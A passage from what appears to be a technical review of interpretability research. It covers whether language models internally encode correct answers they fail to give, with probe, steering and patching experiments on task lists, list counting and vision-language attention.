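These averages include lucky guesses by the probe, which must be removed to estimate the share of errors that are use failures. Suppose the probe can read the right task on a share *s* of the errors and guesses among the eight listed tasks on the rest. Its accuracy is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/8, and the average of 0.321 gives *s* = 0.22. The same calculation gives 0.59 for Pythia-1.4B and less than 0.02 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The true shares may be higher, since the probes had only about 16 training prompts per action and could have missed information that a better probe would find.

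### Changing only the question

Ravulapalli and colleagues ran a query-change control, which keeps the list the same and changes only the question. In this control, the probes scored on average 0.371 above the 0.125 baseline, and 15 of the 16 beat it.

This average includes prompts that the models answered correctly. The highest score, 0.978, belongs to Qwen2.5-14B, which makes hardly any errors. For some models, though, a bound like the one for Lu and colleagues' probe shows that the probe must also follow the question when the model fails. Pythia-1.4B answered 25.9% of the main test prompts correctly, and its probe followed the question 71.4% of the time. If the model does equally well on the control prompts, the probe must be right on at least 61% of the model's errors. The same reasoning gives no bound for Qwen2.5-7B, because the model's accuracy of 0.571 exceeds its probe's 0.515.

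### The repair, step by step

For the repair, Ravulapalli and colleagues used eight models, lists of six tasks and 256 tokens of code-like filler. Suppose the right answer is "sweep". The procedure is:

1. Run the model and note the task it names, for example "paint".
2. Apply the probe to the hidden state at the final token, in the layer chosen beforehand, and take the likeliest of the six listed tasks, for example "sweep".
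3. Add the steering vector from the first section, which points from the average hidden state for "paint" to the average for "sweep". The averages come from the training prompts.
4. Run the remaining layers and read the new answer.

If the probe agrees with the model, the vector is zero and nothing changes. The method never uses the correct answer to the test prompt, although fitting the probe required labelled training prompts.

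Each model had 400 test prompts. The last two columns of the table show how many errors a random vector of the same length repaired, and how many the method repaired when it used the correct answer instead of the probe's.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors repaired | Right answers kept | Repaired by random vector | Repaired with correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 → 0.752 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
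| Pythia-6.9B | 0.323 → 0.693 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 → 0.760 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 → 0.472 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.320 → 0.415 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 → 0.287 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.887 → 0.907 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 → 0.897 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

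Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 0.168 on average (95% interval 0.066 to 0.280), with gains ranging from 0.007 to 0.430. For Qwen2.5-14B, the method corrected about 23 of 44 wrong answers but made about 20 of 356 right answers wrong, a net gain of three. The whole procedure was repeated three times with new prompts on each of four models, and accuracy rose in all 12 runs.

The random vector is a lenient control here. A stricter one would push the model towards one of the five other listed tasks at random, which would pick the right task 20% of the time. The last column roughly indicates how often such a push succeeds, and multiplying it by 20% gives an expected repair rate of 0.19 for Pythia-1.4B, 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.04 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The probe's answer did better than this in all eight models, so the gains do not come only from pushing the model off its first answer.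 Ravulapalli and colleagues did not run this stricter control.

### How much a successful repair proves

As a check on their code, Ravulapalli and colleagues also intervened at the last block. They added the difference between the output vectors of two answer tokens, which directly raises one answer's score and lowers the other's. This repaired 99 to 100% of the errors in every model. The same intervention would work just as well on a model that had ignored the list, so a repair alone is little evidence of what the model knew.

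Supplying the correct label has the same weakness, because the answer comes from the experimenters. This version also keeps every right answer automatically, since the vector is zero whenever the model's answer matches the label. In the main version, the answer comes from the failing run itself. Even then, the gain in accuracy is not the important evidence, because a program that printed the probe's answer could also correct many errors without changing anything inside the model.

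The intervention adds evidence that a change where the probe reads can pass through the remaining layers and determine the answer. This evidence is weaker when few layers remain. In Pythia-1.4B, intervening at layer 12 of 24 with the correct label repaired 94% of the errors. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the intervention was at layer 30 of 32, so a perfect score is less informative. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even the correct label repaired only 18% of the errors at layer 14 of 32, so the later layers respond weakly to this kind of change.

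The vector is the difference between the averages for two answers, whoever the question was about. It pushes the model towards answering "sweep" but does not restore the link between Boris and "sweep". Feng and Steinhardt's label swaps, by contrast, changed which person a country belonged to.

A successful edit also doesn't show that its site is special. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already argued that editing a component gives an incomplete picture of its role. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca-7B more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With simple vectors based on average activations, heads chosen by a probe worked much better than random heads. When they instead trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 randomly picked heads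 one at a time. Five of these each matched the result of training across all the heads on its own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

Ravulapalli and colleagues did not train their vectors in this way, which makes such a result less likely. But they report no comparison with a layer where the probe does badly, so the repair does not show that the chosen layer holds the answer in a way that other layers don't.

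### Pathways that the model does not normally use

A patch can also produce the expected answer by a route that plays no part in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*, the hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*) and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so the network always returns *x*. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always zero. The third carries the signal.

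Now suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two hidden states differ by 4 in the first unit and not in the second. The patch adds half of this difference to each of these units, which turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit, which carries the signal.

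Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They trained a direction inside one MLP to make the model score the wrong name higher. Patching along this direction closed 46.7% of the gap between the two names' scores, but only 13.5% once its disconnected part was removed. Patching the whole MLP widened the gap by 8%. A direction trained in the hidden state after the same layer passed these tests. Patching along it closed 140.7% of the gap, so the wrong name scored higher on average. It still closed 127.5% without the part that the name mover heads cannot read, and patching the whole hidden state closed 123.6%.

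They recommend intervening on the hidden state because everything that earlier layers contribute at that token passes through it. The repair of the task lists does this. Another advantage is that its vector is the difference between two averages, so a dormant direction, which hardly differs between ordinary prompts, mostly cancels out.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling any of this an illusion. They show that the same test also rejects the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of that unit's direction that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

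The two groups also disagree about GPT-2, where the MLP patch changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, and that three patches of this strength would reliably change the answer.

In an experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction shows only that the model will return an answer someone has put into it. This objection partly applies to the task lists too, because the repair vector also encodes an answer. But there the same averages worked on hundreds of new prompts, and the failing run determined which average was used.

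### Testing for hidden pathways

Subtracting averages does not remove the problem entirely, because a large enough edit can move a hidden state outside its usual range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods do this, including edits based on average differences like those Feng and Steinhardt used. The shift is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but misleading if it triggers computation that does not occur in ordinary runs.

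The pushes in the repair were large. The standard push was half as long as the hidden state, and Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried pushes twice as long as the state. With the longer pushes, Pythia-1.4B's gain rose slightly, from 0.430 to 0.453. Qwen2.5-7B's gain fell from 0.112 to 0.050, and the share of its right answers that stayed right fell from 0.79 to 0.61. They report no results for weaker pushes, which would have kept the hidden state closer to its usual range.

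Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the danger by planting hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways have no effect on any ordinary test prompt but can change the answer when an edit pushes the later layers into an unusual state. Switching them off shows which edits depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", between 81 and 100% of the successful edits along trained directions worked mainly through the planted pathway for three of the four kinds of pathway. This supports Makelov and colleagues' concern about directions that researchers optimise for their effect.

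Edits based on average differences looked much safer in unmodified models, including Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen kept later neurons' activations within their range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. For at most 0.2% of successful edits, the lost effect was larger than the score gap of a typical ordinary prompt.

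However, this check misses some pathways almost completely. Among planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94% of the successful edits that depended on neurons leaving their usual range, but at most 2.6% of those that depended on unusual combinations of ordinary values. Measuring how far an edited hidden state was from ordinary ones worked no better. On the pronoun task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary states than genuine successes were. The results make one kind of hidden pathway unlikely for average-difference edits on short grammatical tasks, but Liu and Chen did not test task lists.

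### Where the repair stops working

A re-implementation by Ravulapalli and colleagues used eight models, lists of four tasks and no filler. The probe identified the right answer in 47 to 80% of the errors, compared with 25% for guessing. Repair was less consistent when the intervention site was fixed. It corrected 25 to 59% of errors in four Pythia models, where random vectors corrected 7 to 14%, but at most 19% in the other four models. Even using the correct label repaired only 13 to 38% of errors in those other four. Their hidden states contained a readable answer at that site, but pushing the hidden state there had little influence on the output.

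The probe itself failed on some lists. When a later instruction replaced Boris's task with another one, the probe's accuracy on Pythia-1.4B's errors was 0.307, close to guessing. It was 0.284 when a task applied only within a stated part of the prompt. Telling the model that later instructions replace earlier ones did not help. If the probe cannot read the answer, the method has no target to push towards. In studies of medical triage and trivia, covered in a later section, the probes were accurate but the corrections failed.

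Ravulapalli and colleagues also put the decoded pair back into the prompt, just before the question. Across six models, this raised accuracy by 0.205 on average, while inserting a wrong task in the same format lowered it by 0.096. The largest gain, from 0.279 to 0.687 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, is puzzling because the model's probe followed the question only 21.3% of the time in the main test. If the probe is right that often and its mistakes do as much harm as the inserted wrong tasks, accuracy should reach only about 0.41. The probe may have been better in this experiment, but they did not keep the records of individual trials that could settle this.

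It is also unclear why the models make these errors. Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how strongly the output responds to small changes along the binding direction, and found that this sensitivity was no lower when the models answered wrongly. The later layers can apparently still read the right task, so a stronger signal for another task may outweigh it. That would be a use failure, but nobody has shown it for these models by weakening the competing signal.

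### Fixing the site before seeing new failures

A repair looks more effective than it is if researchers choose where to apply it after seeing which failures it corrects. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, in an experiment with Qwen3-32B. They looked for multiple-choice questions from the reading test ReClor that the model answered correctly in the original wording but failed after a rewording meant to preserve the meaning.

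Hu and colleagues first chose components by their average effect on all rewordings, but on held-out questions the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Only three of the 244 test cases were natural failures, and the edit repaired none of them. The researchers then studied 11 earlier failures, chose the attention output at the last token in layer 54 of 64, and committed to this choice before testing 250 new questions.

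For each failure, Hu and colleagues took the attention output from the original question, subtracted the output from the reworded question, and added the difference to the reworded run. This repaired 13 of 27 new failures. Adding random vectors of the same length repaired none in 108 attempts, four for each failure. But over all 621 rewordings, including those the model answered correctly, the average effect was not clearly positive. Each type of rewording produced only 6 to 11 failures, fewer than the 20 they had set as their minimum for a firm interpretation.

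Unlike the repair of the task lists, this method needs a second run in which the model answers correctly. It therefore cannot show that the right answer was present in the failing run. Attention brings in content from other tokens, so replacing its output may have supplied evidence that the failing run never located.

Hu and colleagues next checked whether the vectors encoded only an answer letter. They put the answer options in four orders, which gave 37 failures, many of them from the same questions. The difference vector computed for each question in its current order repaired 16 of the 37. Vectors from other questions with the same correct letter succeeded in 10 of 148 attempts, so the letter alone does not explain the effect. Most of the rewordings that caused an error did so in only one of the four orders, and none did so in all four.

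The letter still matters, though. When the attention output from the original order was copied into a reordered question, the model chose the old letter in 400 of 1,614 cases, compared with 8 without the edit. These edits were typically about five times as large as the matched ones, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the attention output in layer 54 seems to carry something close to a finished choice of letter, and patching such a site can correct an answer whatever caused the error.

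## Miscounting the items in a list

To count a list, a model has to combine evidence from every item, so it can fail before it forms any count. Two common explanations of miscounting involve this early failure. Either would make miscounting a failure to locate evidence, because the right number would never reach the token where the model forms its answer.

### Split items and thinly spread attention

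Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, attribute counting errors to the way models divide text into tokens. A model reads "strawberry" as a few tokens of several letters each, so it can count the r's correctly only if it learned in training how many each token contains. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to count the letter "a" in strings of 10 to 20 letters, with or without punctuation that made every letter a separate token. The punctuation raised accuracy from 45.7% to 96.8% when the model wrote out its steps, but only from 30.1% to 50.7% when it answered directly. Tokenisation therefore can't fully explain the errors in direct answers. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that models could recognise letters but not count them, and that errors rose most with the number of letters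 occurring more than once.

The second explanation is that attention spreads too thinly over a long list. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if a head's raw scores for *n* tokens differ by at most δ, no token can receive an attention weight above

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

so every weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows. Their proof concerns tasks such as finding the largest number, where the answer depends on one item. Counting depends on all the items, but a similar problem could arise. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the *n* items and the opening bracket. The bracket's share is 1/(*n* + 1), which reveals *n*. Going from 3 items to 4 lowers this share from 0.25 to 0.20, but going from 10 to 11 lowers it only from 0.091 to 0.083, so long lists are harder to tell apart.

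The bound rules nothing out in short prompts, because there it exceeds one. Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.69 in the heads of Gemma 2B, which makes the bound about 296/*n*, so for that model it falls below one only in prompts longer than about 296 tokens.

If tokenisation or thinly spread attention were enough to explain miscounting, different models should fail in similar ways on the same lists. The tokenisation explanation predicts that items made of more tokens are harder to count, and the attention explanation predicts that accuracy falls steadily as lists get longer. Neither predicts that the correct count can be read from the hidden state when the model answers wrongly.

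### Same lists, different errors

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions on seven instruction-tuned models released in 2024 and early 2025. Each prompt asked how many items were inside a pair of brackets and allowed only a single number as the answer. The lists had 3 to 15 items, separated by spaces. Every model received the same 1,300 prompts, which covered five kinds of item, with 20 lists of each kind at each length.

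Qwen2.5-32B did not get steadily worse with length:

| Items in the list | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common English nouns | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Random strings | 100% | 55% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

With common nouns, it nearly always answered 12 for lists of 11, and its answers for lists of 15 tended towards 14. Other models had different patterns. The even-odd gap in the next table is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, across all five kinds of item.

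| Model | Even-odd gap (points) | Accuracy, common nouns | Accuracy, random strings | Most frequent wrong answers, common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | +40 | 70% | 92% | 12, 14, 8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +39 | 45% | 70% | 12, 6, 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +36 | 58% | 77% | 12, 13, 8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +24 | 38% | 46% | 10, 11, 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10 | 86% | 93% | 13, 14, 15 |
| OLMo-2-32B | +5 | 30% | 45% | 11, 8, 9 |
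| Llama-3.1-70B | −24 | 43% | 54% | 11, 10, 12 |

On common nouns, 99% of Llama's wrong answers were too low, compared with 11% of Qwen2.5-72B's. The patterns do not simply follow model family. The smaller Gemma-2-9B settled on one number for longer lists and was more accurate on odd lengths than on even ones.

Every model counted random strings more accurately than common nouns, by 7 to 24 points, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens. In one pair of 11-item lists, the nouns took up 11 tokens and the strings 49. Splitting items into more tokens doesn't make this task harder overall. But random strings look more distinct from one another, which might help a model keep track of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation.

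Another control can't show whether the model counted items or words. Ait Hou and colleagues put one two-word item, such as "new york", in each list, so that a model counting words would give one more than the number of items. On lists with an even number of items, Qwen2.5-32B gave the number of items in about 65 to 78% of trials and the number of words in at most 12.5%. They take this as evidence against word counting. But on lists of 11 items, it answered 12, the number of words, in 85% of trials. The model usually gave the even number in both cases, whether that was the number of items or the number of words.

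The differences between models are evidence against a single shared bottleneck, but each model could still have a poor internal count. If Qwen2.5-32B could not distinguish 11 items from 12 and was biased toward even numbers, it would answer 12 for both lengths, which is close to what it did. A probe could test whether the model distinguishes the two lengths internally.

### Reading the count from wrong answers

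Ait Hou and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the number of items from the last layer's hidden state at the answer position. They used 520 lists of common nouns, 40 of each length, and tested the probe on lists it had not been trained on. They rounded its prediction to the nearest whole number.

For Qwen2.5-32B, the probe was right and the model wrong on 131 lists. That looks like a lot of hidden knowledge, but Ait Hou and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The probe was right on 92.3% of all lists and the model was wrong on 29.6%. If these two facts were unrelated, they would coincide on

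$$0.923 \times 0.296 = 0.273$$

of the lists, or 142 of them. The actual share was 25.2%. In all seven models, the observed share was within about 2 points of the one that independence predicts. An accurate probe and an inaccurate model will always produce many such cases, so their number adds nothing to the two accuracies.

Probe accuracy on failures is more useful, because it can be compared with a baseline. Qwen2.5-32B made 154 errors, and the probe was right on 131 of them, or 85%. Across the seven models, this figure ranged from 85 to 96%. A probe trained on shuffled labels was right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most frequent true length among a model's errors would be right 11 to 26% of the time. The hidden state contained a fairly precise number, since the probe also distinguished 11 from 12 quite well in Qwen2.5-32B, with 85% accuracy on lists of 11 and 75% on lists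 of 12.

The probe may have read the length of the prompt rather than the number of items, though. Each common noun in the example lists is a single token, so the prompt grows by one token per item. Training and testing a probe on lists whose items vary in their number of tokens would separate the two. The signal also doesn't continue in a straight line for longer lists. A probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every longer list and was never right on them.

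Ait Hou and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the number the model gave. On wrong answers, this probe was right only 40 to 76% of the time, so the true count was easier to read than the model's own answer. This is surprising because the model computes its output from the same state. The likely reason is that Qwen and Gemma write "12" as two tokens, "1" and "2". If the answer position is the token before the first digit, the state there has to determine only the "1". When the model answers "12" for a list of 11 items, that first digit is correct and the error occurs at the second.

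This weakens the case for a use failure on the two-digit lists, where Qwen2.5-32B makes most of its errors. If the right count is in the last layer just before the "1", the next token can't use it, because it can read only earlier layers at that position. The count has to be in the state that produces the second digit. *RepProbe* (2026) reports a similar gap between probe and answer in models that count repeated actions in video. It avoids this problem by also comparing the words "one" to "twenty", each of which is a single token.

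### The logit lens

For the second digit, Ait Hou and colleagues supplied the "1" and used the logit lens, with which Lu and colleagues had read middle layers as if each were the last. As a formula, it is

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, Norm is the model's final scaling step and $W_U$ is the output matrix. This is the same as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. It requires no training, so it can't learn the right answers from labels as a probe can.

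The lens assumes that middle layers already store information in the format of the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption often fails. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others, by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a linear correction for each layer, called the tuned lens. Even a well-calibrated lens shows only what a state contains. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first in the middle of the network, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top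 token.

When Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B miscounted lists of 11, 13 and 15 items, the lens favoured the correct second digit in the middle layers. The wrong digit overtook it only in late layers, reaching a final average probability of 0.77 to 0.92. This is stronger evidence than the probe result that the correct number was present where the model produced its answer. But all these lists had odd lengths, so the same pattern would appear if the lens favoured odd digits in middle layers regardless of the list.

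### Reversing a late MLP

Ait Hou and colleagues then looked for the component responsible. In eight Qwen2.5-32B failures, the late MLPs seemed to push the hidden state towards the wrong digit. The researchers therefore multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5, which reverses its push at half strength, and reran the model. Doing this in the best layer corrected six of the eight errors.

They had chosen that layer because it worked on those eight errors. For a fairer estimate, they took all the failures on lists of 11, 13 and 15 items (between 102 and 112 per model), chose the best of 16 late layers using one half, and tested it on the other half. Averaged over 20 random splits, the repair rate was 20% for Qwen2.5-32B, 25% for Qwen2.5-14B and 5.5% for Gemma-2-27B. An earlier test on eight Gemma failures had suggested a repair rate of about 69%.

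These rates don't count the right answers that the reversal broke. When Ait Hou and colleagues applied it to right and wrong answers alike in Qwen2.5-32B, it fixed 84 answers and broke 182. If this test covered all 1,300 prompts, the reversal fixed about 22% of the wrong answers and broke about 20% of the right ones, and accuracy fell because the model had started with more right answers than wrong ones. Rescaling the MLP by other factors raised accuracy on lists of even length from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered it on lists of odd length from 65.3% to 58.1%.

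Steering towards the known correct count, with vectors built from averages like those for the task lists, had the same trade-off. At best, it corrected 28 to 43% of the errors in the three models. In Gemma, comparable steering lowered accuracy from 100% to 35% on a sample of lists that the model had counted correctly.

In the most direct test of the probe, Ait Hou and colleagues changed only the value that the probe reads, setting it to the right count, and they report a null result. The probe can read the right number, but nothing shows that later layers use that signal. Reversing the MLP does change answers, so this MLP causes some errors in Qwen. However, the reversal breaks more answers than it fixes, which should not happen if it were releasing a stored count. The results are much stronger evidence that the right number can be decoded than that the model knows it.

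Changing the prompt worked far better. When the models had to list the items before giving the number, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B were right on 98 to 100% of lists, and OLMo-2-32B was right on 100% of even lists and 97% of odd ones. The models can evidently find every item, though writing the list also gives them text that they don't have when they answer directly.

### Rival mechanisms

Three other studies from 2026 also find readable counts behind wrong answers, but they propose different mechanisms.

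In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) locates the problem in the output matrix, which has one row for each token. The score for "3" is the dot product of the hidden state and the row for "3", so a change in the hidden state at right angles to that row doesn't affect the score. In Qwen3-8B, the direction that encoded the count was almost at right angles to the rows for numbers, with an average cosine of 0.016, about the same as for a random direction.

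Retraining only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9 raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among those digits, but lowered it from 7.2% to zero when the model could write freely. The retrained rows are in effect another linear probe fitted to the right answers, so their success adds little to what the first probe showed. Training a small addition to the attention weights instead raised accuracy in free writing to 83.1%. This may have worked by bringing better evidence to the final token, which would mean that it fixed a failure to locate evidence.

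Garcia's results contain a counterexample to the geometric explanation. On more natural prompts about dogs, tools or books, Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% correctly when restricted to digits, yet the average cosine was 0.015. If the same misalignment is present when the model mostly succeeds, it can't by itself explain why the model fails.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) uses lists of one repeated word, such as "apple" ten times, and attributes counting errors to a late MLP that overwrites the correct count. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8 for ten apples. According to the logit lens, the MLP in layer 14 changed the leading number from 12 to 8, so the number it overwrote was also wrong. Switching off this MLP never produced the right count. The answer stayed at 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words and changed to 16 for lists of 12 and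 15.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the error depends on the format. The model answered 14 for ten apples separated by spaces and 10 when commas separated them. Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP with its average on lists of ten different words. For 10, 11 and 12 apples, the answers became 11, 11 and 13. The one correct answer may be a coincidence, because the model also answers 11 for ten different words. Venkatesh's probes have the same weakness as Ait Hou and colleagues' probe, since each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer. Venkatesh also fitted them on only 13 prompts.

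*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models count letters in words, the last layers suppress the right answer. The models tested did about as well as random guessing among 1, 2 and 3. Probes read the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers at the last token of the word, but in Qwen2.5-3B accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms. Some of the information therefore seems to get lost between the two tokens, which would be a locating failure.

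Datta and colleagues measured suppression only when the model answered incorrectly, as the probability of the model's answer minus that of the right answer. This difference has to be positive in the last layer, because the model's answer has the highest probability there. A late rise in the difference shows when the choice became final, but not that the right answer had been ahead earlier. They did not test a repair.

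*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) shifted the count signal at every item, from the middle layers onward, to test whether it affects the answer. The answer moved in three of six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift. Random shifts of the same size had little effect, as did edits at the token where the answer forms. In these three models, the count builds up across the items and reaches the final token only late, which may explain why editing the probe's reading at the answer position had no effect in Ait Hou and colleagues' experiment. On lists too long for the models to count reliably, shifting the signal moved the answer by at most 0.1 per item, although the signal still rose with the true count in the earliest layer tested.

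## Looking at the right part of an image and answering wrongly

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures using a language model like those described so far. A separate network, the image encoder, divides the picture into a grid of patches and computes a vector for each. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses 576 patches. A small projection network converts these vectors into the format of the language model's hidden states, and they enter the prompt as image tokens alongside the tokens of the question. Attention heads can read from these image tokens the same way they read from word tokens.

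Evidence can also be lost in the encoder. If its vectors don't distinguish a 3 from an 8 on a receipt, an attention head can attend to the right patch and still not retrieve the information needed to tell which digit is there.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, argue that many errors arise after this stage. They used a collection of questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence in each image, and measured how much attention the patches in the boxes received. For a group of tokens *G* in an input of *n* tokens, the *relative attention per token* is

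$$\frac{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G} A_j}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j}$$

where $A_j$ is the attention weight on token *j*, averaged over all heads in a layer. If 20 of 1,000 tokens receive 6% of the attention, their value is 3, or three times the average.

Early layers attended mostly to the question. Image tokens gained attention in deeper layers, though each still received less on average than a text token. In LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma models, the deeper layers attended more to patches inside the boxes than to other patches, even when the model answered wrongly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models perceived the evidence but failed to use it.

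These are averages over many trials, so they can hide errors in which the model missed the evidence. An average of 3 on wrong answers could come from values of 5 for the evidence in 60% of them and zero in the other 40%. Even in the 60%, a large weight shows only which part of the image a layer read from.

### Do attention weights explain an answer?

In 2019, researchers disagreed over how much they could learn about a prediction from a large attention weight. They mostly studied models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time.

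Jain and Wallace compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: how sensitive the output was to small changes in the word, and how much the output changed when they removed it. The correlations were mostly weak. To find the alternative weights described in the first section, which left the prediction nearly unchanged, they kept the word vectors fixed and either shuffled the original weights or searched for very different ones.

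Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Removing the largest weight seldom changed the network's decision. They then removed weights one after another until the decision changed, which should happen quickly if the most important weights go first. Ordering the weights by gradient (the sensitivity of the output to each weight), or by the product of gradient and weight, usually took fewer removals than ordering them by size.

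In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each input, even though a trained network might never produce them. They instead trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. The new networks could do this, but their predictions usually differed somewhat from the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the original weights to a simpler network that looked at each word separately. It did better with these weights than with equal ones, so the weights did contain information about which words mattered. On some datasets, though, a network with fixed, equal weights did about as well as one that learned its weights, so attention could explain little there.

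The two sides' results are compatible. Attention weights give some information about which inputs matter, but different weights can produce the same prediction, so a claim about a particular model needs further testing.

Later methods add what the weights leave out. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of the vector that a head actually moves. A token with a large weight can contribute little if its vector is short. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability*, combine attention with gradients:

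$$\bar{A} = \text{mean}_h\left[(\nabla A_h \odot A_h)^+\right]$$

Here $A_h$ holds the attention weights of head *h*, $\nabla A_h$ holds the gradients of the answer's score with respect to them, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign replaces negative products with zero. The method then accumulates these values across layers.

Attention blocking is a form of ablation. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) adds −∞ to the raw attention scores between chosen tokens and the image tokens, which makes the corresponding attention weights exactly zero. Blocking only the answer's tokens still lets them use anything the question's tokens have already copied from the image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that blocking a path shows how much damage its loss does, but not whether the model normally uses it.

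### Highlighting the region that received attention

Liu and colleagues tested whether the attended regions could improve the answers. They first scored every layer by how well its attention matched the human boxes on 100 questions. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a random patch inside a box receives more attention than a random patch outside, so 0.5 is chance level. They kept the best 10% of layers in each model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these were layers 14, 15, 17 and 19 of 32, with an average score of 0.92, compared with 0.84 over all layers. Even at 0.92, about 45 of LLaVA's 576 patches would be outside the box but receive more attention than a typical patch inside it.

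For each new question, they averaged the attention in the chosen layers, smoothed the result into a map, and darkened the image wherever attention was low. Patches with the lowest possible score lost half their brightness. The model then answered from the altered image. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over four benchmarks, and the gain on each benchmark in percentage points. The benchmarks use text in photographs (TextVQA), scanned documents (DocVQA), receipts (SROIE) and infographics (InfographicVQA).

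| Model | Average | TextVQA | DocVQA | SROIE | InfographicVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5% → 49.6% | +26.9 | +4.7 | +2.5 | +10.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4% → 54.1% | +8.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4% → 78.4% | +4.4 | +2.8 | +6.7 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3% → 75.8% | +5.6 | +3.6 | +7.3 | +9.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.6% → 61.2% | +5.1 | +5.9 | +4.1 | +3.2 |
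| Gemma-3-27B | 69.3% → 75.3% | +6.7 | +4.9 | +4.9 | +7.4 |
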